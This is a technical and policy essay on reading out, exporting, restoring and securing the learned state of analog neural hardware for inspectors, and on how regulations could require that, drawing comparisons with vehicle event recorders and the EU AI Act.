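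Temperature sensors would need to be accurate to within 0.14 °C to keep the error from temperature below 0.5%, given the 3.7% change per degree implied by Syed and colleagues' measurements. A large chip would need several sensors, because some parts run hotter than others.

Write access to signals should be separate from write access to the learned state, because signals are safer to change. Hardware that trains by backpropagation has a backward path through its arrays, which an inspector could use to obtain gradients. Nandakumar and colleagues estimate that the backward pass uses 4.9 nanojoules (nJ) per image and the forward pass 16.2 nJ. Their backward pass stops one layer before the input, though, so computing a gradient for the input would also require a backward pass through the largest array.

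### Does mixed-precision training keep a digital copy?

Some analog training systems keep digital records for reasons unrelated to inspection. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the update to a weight is a sum of contributions from many examples, which largely cancel. If two examples contribute +10.0 and −9.9, the true total is 0.1, and a small rounding error in either number can erase it. In mixed-precision training, the analog array therefore does the large multiplications while a digital processor adds up the updates.

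Many updates are smaller than the change made by a single programming pulse, so the processor collects them in a buffer H. If ΔW is the new update and ε the average effect of one pulse, it calculates

H ← H + ΔW,
N = H/ε, rounded towards zero,
H ← H − Nε,

and sends N pulses to the cell. Nandakumar and colleagues used ε = 0.096. Three updates of 0.04 bring the buffer to 0.12, so the processor sends one pulse and keeps the remaining 0.024.

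This buffer holds only the part of the updates that the array has not yet received. The processor does not check what each pulse did, because checking takes time and energy, so the learned weights exist only in the array. The next example runs on the array as it is, and later updates correct the errors that matter.

A running total of the pulses sent to each cell would not reliably record its weight. If each pulse misses its target by about half its size at random, the total is off by about 2.2 pulses after 20 pulses, and training has meanwhile adapted to the cell's true conductance. To keep a reliable digital record, the processor would have to store the exact weight and adjust the cell until it matched. On Nandakumar and colleagues' chip, each round of programming and checking takes about 2.5 microseconds, with a limit of 20 rounds, so a write could take up to 50 microseconds, compared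 with 50 nanoseconds for a single unchecked pulse.

Nandakumar and colleagues also estimated how much the digital processing reduces the efficiency gain. Their mixed-precision design would use 83 nJ per training image, 173 times less than a digital design with 32-bit numbers. Calculating and storing the updates takes 62 of the 83 nJ. If updates used no energy, the gain would be about 680 times, so the digital processing reduces it by at most three-quarters. A fully digital design with 4-bit weights, which anyone could copy exactly, would use 23 times as much energy as the mixed-precision one. These figures come from circuit designs for a network with fewer than 200,000 weights, and a larger system could have quite different ratios.

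The experiment on the real chip amounted to repeated export, because the researchers read the conductances, did the multiplications in software, and sent programming pulses back to the chip. The network classified 97.73% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.30% for training entirely in software. Accuracy based on later readouts fell by 0.3% in just over a month. But this chip reads one cell at a time, so the experiment left out the errors that arise when hundreds of cells share a wire.

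Wu and colleagues simulated the same approach with language models of up to 123.6 million parameters. The analog models did slightly worse than digital ones at every size, but improved with size at nearly the same rate. Wu and colleagues did not model the energy used by their precise converters, so the simulations do not show that training this way would be efficient.

If such systems do become practical, a snapshot for resuming training from the same point must include more than the array's conductances. It also needs the buffer and the two running averages per weight that the usual training algorithm keeps. At 32 bits each, these three numbers take 12 bytes per weight, compared with one byte for an 8-bit conductance. Some circuits also lose part of the learned state when the power goes off. *A Hybrid FeMFET-CMOS Analog Synapse Circuit for Neural Network Training and Inference* (Kazemi,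 Rajaei and colleagues, 2020) proposes a circuit with 6-bit weights, in which only the most significant bits survive without power. The other bits are used only for training, so an export meant only to re-run the frozen network can omit them.

### Exchange formats

Outsiders also need to be able to interpret the exported file. The Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation (NIR) is a common format for spiking networks, introduced by Pedersen, Abreu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuromorphic Intermediate Representation*. An NIR file describes a network as a graph built from 11 basic operations. One of them, the leaky integrator, follows

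τ dv/dt = (v_leak − v) + R i,

where *v* is the neuron's voltage and *i* its input. The file records the time constant τ, the resting voltage v_leak and the resistance R.

Pedersen and colleagues loaded the same files into seven simulators and four digital chips, though not every platform could run every network. A network without feedback that recognises handwritten digits scored between 95.4% and 98.5%. Results were far less consistent for a network with feedback that recognises Braille letters, because feedback magnifies small differences between platforms. One version scored 95.0% in the simulator used to train it and 48.6% on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. Pedersen and colleagues attribute such gaps to differences in how each platform models a neuron, in rounding, and in the timing of events on some chips.

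*SNN-MLIR* (2026) calls an NIR file a mathematical description of a network, not an executable program. The file leaves rounding and scheduling to whoever runs the network. NIR can represent analog neurons, but Pedersen and colleagues tested no analog chips, and their list of operations includes no learning rule. An export from a device-bound learner would also have to include how each value was measured and with what error, the temperature and supply voltages, the converter settings, and any known device-specific constants.

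### An export budget

Suppose a device has ten billion synapses, about 600 times as many cells as IBM's phase-change chip. At 8 bits each, its learned state takes 10 GB. If it has 1,000 converters that each make a million readings per second, the speed of the one on Nandakumar and colleagues' chip, one pass takes

10,000,000,000 / (1,000 × 1,000,000 per second) = 10 seconds.

Averaging 100 passes to reduce noise takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If each weight is the difference between two cells, all these figures double.

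The readings averaged for each cell should come from separate passes. Reading one cell 100 times in a row takes only a tenth of a millisecond, and slow noise hardly changes in that time, so averaging would not remove it.

Exporting the state takes too little energy to be an obstacle. *SimSkip* (2026) models one 8-bit conversion at 1.929 pJ, which comes to 1.9 joules for all 100 passes. Sending every pass to off-chip memory at the rate given above takes another 32 joules. The total, about 34 joules, would run a 10-watt lamp for 3.4 seconds, but it leaves out the energy used by the control circuits.

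The pauses matter more, because one pass every hour would take the device out of service for 0.3% of the time, and 100 passes every hour would take it out for 28%. A sensible schedule might be a single pass every hour and 100 passes once a day, which would take about 1.4%. A quick check could also show when an extra checkpoint is worthwhile. *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection* (2023) describes a way to detect faults in memristor hardware with a single test input, where earlier methods needed between 10 and 10,000. The method is meant to detect hardware faults and variations, so it might miss a learned change.

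Moving the data off the chip can also be a bottleneck. One 10 GB pass through a single-wire test port at 50 MHz would take 27 minutes, so the export needs a faster connection.

A thousand converters is very few for a crossbar. IBM's chip has one for every 1,024 cells, and at that density a pass would take about a millisecond. A thousand is more realistic for a circuit that keeps its signals analog throughout and uses converters only for inspection. Having so few converters saves the most energy but also makes this kind of circuit the slowest to read.

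Learning has to stop during the readout because otherwise the file combines values from different times. For example, two weights that must add up to 1 might start at 0.6 and 0.4, and learning might change them to 0.4 and 0.6 during the readout. If the converter reads the first weight before the change and the second after it, the file records 0.6 and 0.6, a state the device never had.

Learning can be fast enough to change many weights while they are being read out. Nandakumar and colleagues' chip would take 0.4 seconds to read the 397,520 cells in their network. At their estimated training speed of 2 microseconds per image, with one pulse for every two images, learning would send about 99,000 pulses in that time, or about one for every four cells.

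Conductance keeps drifting during the freeze. A cell with the median drift exponent reported by Syed and colleagues, programmed one minute before a 17-minute readout begins, loses about 1.7% of its conductance during the readout. If the readout begins an hour after the last programming instead, the loss is about 0.15%. An inspector can reasonably wait that long for a routine checkpoint, but not after an accident.

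### An acceptance test

An export function works if someone can use the exported file to restore the device's behaviour. The buyer or inspector should first test this on an expendable device of the same design, because the test erases what the device has learned. Before the test, they freeze the device, run the same 10,000 inputs twice, and agree on the tolerances. The figures in the table assume that the two runs differ on 1% of inputs.

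| Step | What to compare | Example tolerance | Likely meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Answers before and after the readout | 1.3% disagreement | Reading disturbs the device |
| Erase | Accuracy after erasing | No better than guessing | Some learned state lies outside the part erased |
| Re-import to the same device | Answers before the export and after the re-import | 1.5% disagreement | The file is incomplete, or writing is inaccurate |
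| Import to a second device | Answers from the original and the second device | 5% disagreement | The learner is bound to its device |

The erasure ensures that the device cannot pass the next step by keeping its old state. The test inputs should include some that the device got wrong before the erasure, because an inspector needs the restored device to reproduce the original's faults.

Writing takes longer than reading. With 1,000 writing circuits and up to 50 microseconds per cell, re-importing ten billion cells could take about eight minutes. *Analog Weight Update Rule in Ferroelectric Hafnia, using pico-Joule Programming Pulses* (2026) concerns memory cells whose programming pulses use picojoules of energy. Even at 100 pJ per cell, rewriting the whole device would use only one joule.

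The test should allow device-specific calibration of the second device, which Fischer and colleagues consider typically necessary, as long as the calibration uses only measurements of that device's components. The test should not allow further training on the task, because the second device could then pass even with a poor file.

Exported state is still useful even if it can be loaded only onto the original device. The inspector can restore a saved state to repeat a trial from the same starting point or undo a damaging intervention. But the inspector cannot run trials in parallel on copies, or recover the learner from the file if the device is destroyed.

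If a developer claims that the snapshot is complete enough to resume learning, the device should pass a further test in which it trains on a fixed set of examples, returns to the saved state and trains on the same examples again. Programming the device is partly random, so the test needs several repetitions, and the results should vary no more than they do without the export and re-import. No one appears to have published the full sequence for an analog learner.

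### Securing the ports

An attacker can also use a port built for inspection. In 2004 Bo Yang, Kaijie Wu and Ramesh Karri showed how to recover the secret key of an encryption chip by running it briefly, switching it to test mode and reading the scan chain. On a device-bound learner, the same kind of access could expose users' recent inputs as well as the learned state.

Two common defences would prevent the port from exporting the chip's state. Some makers burn out a fuse after factory testing, which closes the port permanently. Others have the chip clear its memory whenever it enters test mode. This works well for protecting a key if the owner has another copy, but it would destroy a learned state that exists only on that chip.

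Keeping the export port and controlling who can use it is better than removing it. The device can require a cryptographic response before opening the port, record each use in a signed log, and encrypt the export before it leaves the chip. If export requires two keys, one held by the developer and the other by the auditor, neither can export the state alone. Limiting the port's speed also makes theft harder, but it slows honest inspection too. At 1 MB per second, exporting 10 GB takes nearly three hours, and the device has to stay frozen throughout.

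Device-binding gives some protection against theft, because stolen settings may work badly on other hardware. The thief could still use them as a starting point for further training, or run them in software that simulates the original device's measured flaws. A design that passes the second-device step loses this protection. Leaving out the export port would not prevent theft, since attackers have extracted weights from a crossbar by physical probing.

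Tampering through write access is a greater danger, because small coordinated changes to many cells could alter the device's behaviour and still pass an auditor's comparison of readouts. The write circuits should therefore have their own power supply, with a sealed switch that stays off in normal service. The device should import only files signed by the owner, and the learner's outputs should not be able to operate the port. Designers who want a read-only port should choose a memory that they can read without disturbing it, because restoring a cell after each reading requires writing to it.

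## Writing a requirement for observability and state export

Export features take up chip area and slow the chip, so many makers will leave them out unless a law, a standard or a large buyer requires them. Whoever writes the requirement will have to define an adequate export for hardware that hardly exists yet. They can borrow some of the wording from older rules for cars, aircraft and robots, and the history of those rules shows how makers can comply without providing what investigators need.

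### What existing rules demand

An event data recorder saves a car's speed, braking and throttle position from the moments before a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2006), a rule from the US road-safety regulator, set uniform requirements for recording these data accurately, storing them, preserving them through a crash and retrieving them afterwards. For example, the recorded speed must be accurate to within 1 km/h, and the manufacturer must ensure that a tool for reading the data is on the market.

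The 2006 rule required five seconds of data before a crash, sampled twice a second. NHTSA later found that five seconds captured less than 1% of total event time at intersections, whereas 20 seconds captures up to 95% of the stages of crossing one. Drivers and anti-lock brakes can also act in the half second between samples. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) therefore requires 20 seconds of data at ten samples a second, which most manufacturers must phase in between September 2028 and September 2031.

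Flight recorders keep far more. US rules require airliners built since August 2002 to record 88 quantities and keep at least the last 25 hours of operation. The recorder's memory must survive an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C.

New cars in the United States have had to have an on-board diagnostic port since the 1996 model year. The plug and fault codes are standard, so a mechanic can use one reader on any make. The diagnostic system must generally warn the driver before a fault raises emissions above 1.5 times the legal limit.

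None of these devices records what a machine has learned. The IEEE Standards Association complains in *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* that the recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postpones this duty, along with other high-risk rules, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A slow change in millions of conductances is not obviously an event, so a maker could probably comply by logging inputs, outputs and faults without reading the learned state.

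The voluntary standard IEEE 7001 goes further into a robot's decisions. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which scores a system from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For accident investigators, the levels for robots are cumulative:

| Level | What the robot's maker provides |
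|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | A dated log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | The same log in an existing standard format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

A robot could reach level 5 without saving its learned state. Winfield and colleagues accept that transparency may be very difficult to design into systems that learn continually, but they still want people to score such systems because a low score exposes the lack of transparency.

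No existing or proposed rule appears to require hardware that learns in place to export its learned state. Some laws cover such hardware for other purposes. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes machines that adapt after deployment, whatever hardware they run on. The 2026 amendment adds a code for "AI systems that learn from their environment", but the code only identifies which assessment bodies are competent to examine them. Export controls on dual-use goods list "neural computers", defined by their hardware's ability to modify its own weights and connections in response to earlier data. Those controls restrict where the machines can be sent but do not require that anyone be able to read their learned state.

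The EU's machinery law comes closest to such a requirement. According to the European Parliament, it requires third-party assessment of safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. An assessor could ask how such a component changes, but the category's wording does not cover saving or restoring what the component has learned.

### The drafter's choices

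A rule can select which systems to cover by capability, by use, or by whether they learn after sale. Capability thresholds based on digital operations may miss analog hardware, and the Illinois audit law might have this problem. Selecting by use focuses the rule on the systems that could do the most harm, but also covers many that have an ordinary weight file.

Learning after sale is a poor test of whether a system needs an export function. It would exclude a chip that its maker trained in place and then froze, which has no usable copy, and include a digital system that updates its weights every night, even though anyone with access can copy the file. The term "self-evolving behaviour" is also open to dispute. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, interprets it as including models that stopped learning before sale, which would cover most machine learning.

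A better rule would cover any device whose behaviour the maker cannot reproduce on another device within a stated tolerance. A maker who wanted an exemption could use a transfer test to show that the behaviour can be reproduced. For devices the rule covers, the intended and foreseeable uses would determine how strict the duties are. The rule could exempt laboratory prototypes, as does the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. The word "temporary" is worth keeping, because a laboratory might otherwise run one large learner for years under the exemption.

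The requirement should list what must be observable: the learned state, the digital parts and converter settings, the temperature and supply voltages, the inputs since the last export, and internal signals at agreed points. A right to "source code" would not be enough, because the machinery law defines source code as software in a programming language that humans can understand, which excludes conductances.

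The requirement should define its tolerance in terms of behaviour, because the same reading error per cell can have a small or a ruinous effect depending on the network. A clause could limit how many more answers change after a restoration than between two ordinary runs. The figure belongs in a technical standard, which is easier to revise than a statute. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that harmonised standards for AI under the machinery law are not yet available, so they could still include such a figure.

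The rule also needs to limit the time between exports. If learning changes 1% of a device's answers per day, and investigators can accept a record that is wrong on 0.25% of them, the device needs an export every six hours. NHTSA set its sampling rate similarly, based on how fast the relevant actions happen.

**Who may demand an export?** In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data in a car's event recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others may obtain it only under listed exceptions, such as safety research that does not disclose the owner's identity. A rule for learning devices could also give the owner control of the data. It would need an exception for accident investigators, because an owner whose robot has injured a visitor may prefer to refuse an export. The maker should not be able to demand an export whenever it likes.

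An IEEE vehicle group warned NHTSA that outsiders could use a car's diagnostic port after a crash to copy or delete the evidence, and proposed locking the data with encrypted keys. NHTSA declined because the proposal was outside the scope of that rulemaking. A rule for device-bound learners should specify access controls from the start.

**How long must records be kept?** A car's recorder overwrites its data unless a crash exceeds the trigger threshold. This suits sudden events, but a learned fault can build up for months without crossing any such threshold. The AI Act's original text requires logs to be kept for at least six months. For a device-bound learner, a reasonable scheme would be to keep the export made at delivery for the life of the device, keep later exports for a fixed period, and preserve all of them after an incident.

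If an export requirement applied only to devices with an export port, the easiest way to comply would be to leave out the port. The US recorder rule is limited in this way. It applies only to vehicles "equipped with an event data recorder" and does not require manufacturers to fit one. One reason NHTSA gave for delaying the new requirements was that some manufacturers might otherwise have disabled their recorders. The rule has worked tolerably because over 99% of new vehicles have a recorder anyway, according to an estimate cited by a road-safety group. We can't assume that analog learners will have export ports without a requirement to include them.

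The rule should therefore state what happens if a device has no working export. It might restrict the device to low-risk uses, or require the maker to freeze it before delivery and test it individually. If the port instead breaks in service, a freeze and a repair deadline may be enough.

### Four forms of rule

| Form | Sample clause | A way to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Named hardware feature | Every covered device must have a port that reads each element changed by learning, and a switch that stops learning. | Fit a port that is too coarse to be useful |
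| Performance standard | The maker must be able to export the learned state, erase it and restore it, with no more than 1.5% of test answers changing. | Build the device to recognise the test |
| Disclosure only | Before sale, the maker must publish which parts of the learned state an inspector can read, and how accurately. | Publish that the answer is "none", and sell the device anyway |
| Bar on high-risk use | Nobody may use a covered device to lift or restrain people unless its design has passed an export test. | Sell it for some other stated purpose |

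A requirement for a named feature is easy to check, since an inspector only has to find the port and try the switch. But a clause written for memristors may make no sense for a photonic mesh, and a maker could satisfy it with low-precision 4-bit converters. Adding a required accuracy closes that loophole and turns the clause into a performance standard.

A performance standard leaves the method to the maker, who might even keep an exact digital copy of every weight. But the device could meet the standard only when someone tests it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Inspectors can make this harder by buying devices from ordinary shops and choosing the test inputs themselves. They should also choose which of several earlier exports the device has to restore, so that a hidden backup of its latest state doesn't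 help it pass.

Disclosure is the least demanding requirement and the easiest to satisfy without achieving anything. Under the IEEE draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one of the five groups, and level 1 for users is a manual. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading, and want the maker to report the score for every group. This would help a hospital or an insurer that can refuse to deal with a poorly documented machine more than it would help a family buying a robot.

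A ban on use puts the burden on the maker, because an unreadable device cannot enter the protected market. A Robohub article on the IEEE project proposes a broad ban that would make it illegal to operate an autonomous system without something like a flight recorder. The reach of a narrower ban depends on how the law defines the use. In the EU's 2026 amendment, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks, and a component intended solely for user assistance or convenience has none. The same definition also includes components whose failure endangers people, which limits what a maker can gain by describing a component as harmless. A drafter could also include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is already part of judging hazards under the machinery law.

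The most defensible combination is to bar devices from dangerous uses until they pass a performance test, and to require disclosure for all other uses. The only feature the law should name is a switch that freezes learning, because a device that cannot stop learning will keep changing the evidence while people are still debating how to interpret it.

### Whether to act before the hardware exists

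The argument for acting early is that no software update can add a missing read port to a finished chip. Hardware rules can also take effect slowly, as they have for car recorders. Congress ordered the longer recording period in December 2015, NHTSA issued the rule in December 2024, and most manufacturers don't have to comply fully until September 2031. Suppliers told NHTSA that they finish software 18 months before production. They also said that longer recordings might need larger capacitors to preserve the data in a power failure, and that these could require new circuit boards and housings.

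The recorder case is weaker evidence that late changes are expensive. The road-safety group Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety said that the upgrade needed only minimal software changes and a little more memory. NHTSA estimated that delaying the upgrade would save the industry $35.5–89.8 million. That is two and a half times the annual cost of upgrading the recorders, because manufacturers avoid the full cost in the first year of the delay, then three-quarters, half and a quarter of it in the following years. The estimate does not measure the extra cost of redesigning a car in the middle of its production run.

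Opponents of an early mandate can point out that no large device-bound learner exists, so detailed rules for one would be guesses. A rule limited to dangerous uses mostly avoids this problem, since it would affect hardly anyone now but would let designers know what they will eventually need. The objection is still a strong one against specifying a converter type or numerical tolerance today.

Cost and lost efficiency are harder to judge. NHTSA estimated that the recorder upgrade would cost $0.87 per vehicle for software alone and $2.20 with full hardware changes, but a car already has digital measurements to store. An analog learner needs extra circuits to produce them, and nobody has measured their cost or their effect on efficiency in a self-adjusting circuit. The benefits are also uncertain. NHTSA could not estimate how many lives better crash data would save, and a regulator of learning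 hardware would have even less evidence.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because an export could preserve information the device no longer holds. Encryption limits who can read the file, but the household may want the information deleted. Perhaps nobody knows which conductances to erase to remove one visitor's voice. Short retention periods are the best protection available, but investigators want a long history. For a household device, the drafter should probably accept the shorter history and require longer retention only after an incident.

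Some people may also prefer device-bound systems because they are harder for a thief to steal and harder for the system itself to copy. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can conflict with security, where a lack of transparency is often the first line of defence. A rule can preserve much of this protection by requiring restoration only to the original device. The remaining risk is that someone runs the export in a software simulation. This matters little for a vacuum cleaner, but for a system that would be dangerous in many copies, the rule might allow exports only into sealed storage on the premises, where inspectors could use them under supervision.

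### A home robot under each form

Suppose a company sells a home robot that tidies, fetches things and helps a frail owner out of a chair. Its analog chip has 100 million cells and learns the layout of the house, the voices of the people in it and how the owner moves. The EU's machinery law might not apply to the robot, because the law excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules. A robot with a wireless connection could well be excluded.

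If the law specifies hardware features, the maker has to add a freeze switch and read access to all 100 million cells. With 100 converters that each make a million readings per second, reading every cell takes one second and can be done while the robot charges at night. At one byte per cell, each export is 100 MB, and 90 nights of exports total 9 GB. If the cells store their values as charge, the robot also needs enough reserve power to finish an export when its battery fails. Under this law, the maker does not have to prove that anyone can restore the robot from the file.

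Under a performance standard, the maker has to prove this. It would let sample robots learn in test homes, then export, erase and restore their learned states. As in the earlier factory example, 59 randomly chosen robots with no failures would be enough to support a claimed failure rate below 5%. The maker would have to repeat the test after any chip change that could affect the export. The files don't have to work in another robot, so a customer whose chip burns out still loses everything the robot had learned.

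A disclosure rule requires little more than an honest data sheet. Winfield and colleagues describe a fictional hospital vacuum cleaner that needs only level 3 for accident investigators, partly because it will not learn. By that reasoning, the home robot should reach level 4, which requires a log of the reasons for its decisions. If the maker cannot extract those reasons from the chip, it must report level 3 or lower. The maker may still sell the robot, and the owner's family may never read the data sheet.

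With a bar on high-risk use, the maker could sell the robot without an export function for tidying, but not for helping people out of chairs. The maker might add a separate digital controller for lifting, with an ordinary weight file that inspectors can copy, and leave only the tidying to the analog chip. This would be a good result if the digital controller made every decision about when and how to lift. If the analog chip still decided when to offer an arm, it would still control part of the high-risk task. The maker might instead call the robot a "companion" and leave lifting out of the manual, but a clause covering foreseeable use would still apply if the advertisements showed an elderly man pulling himself up on the robot's arm.
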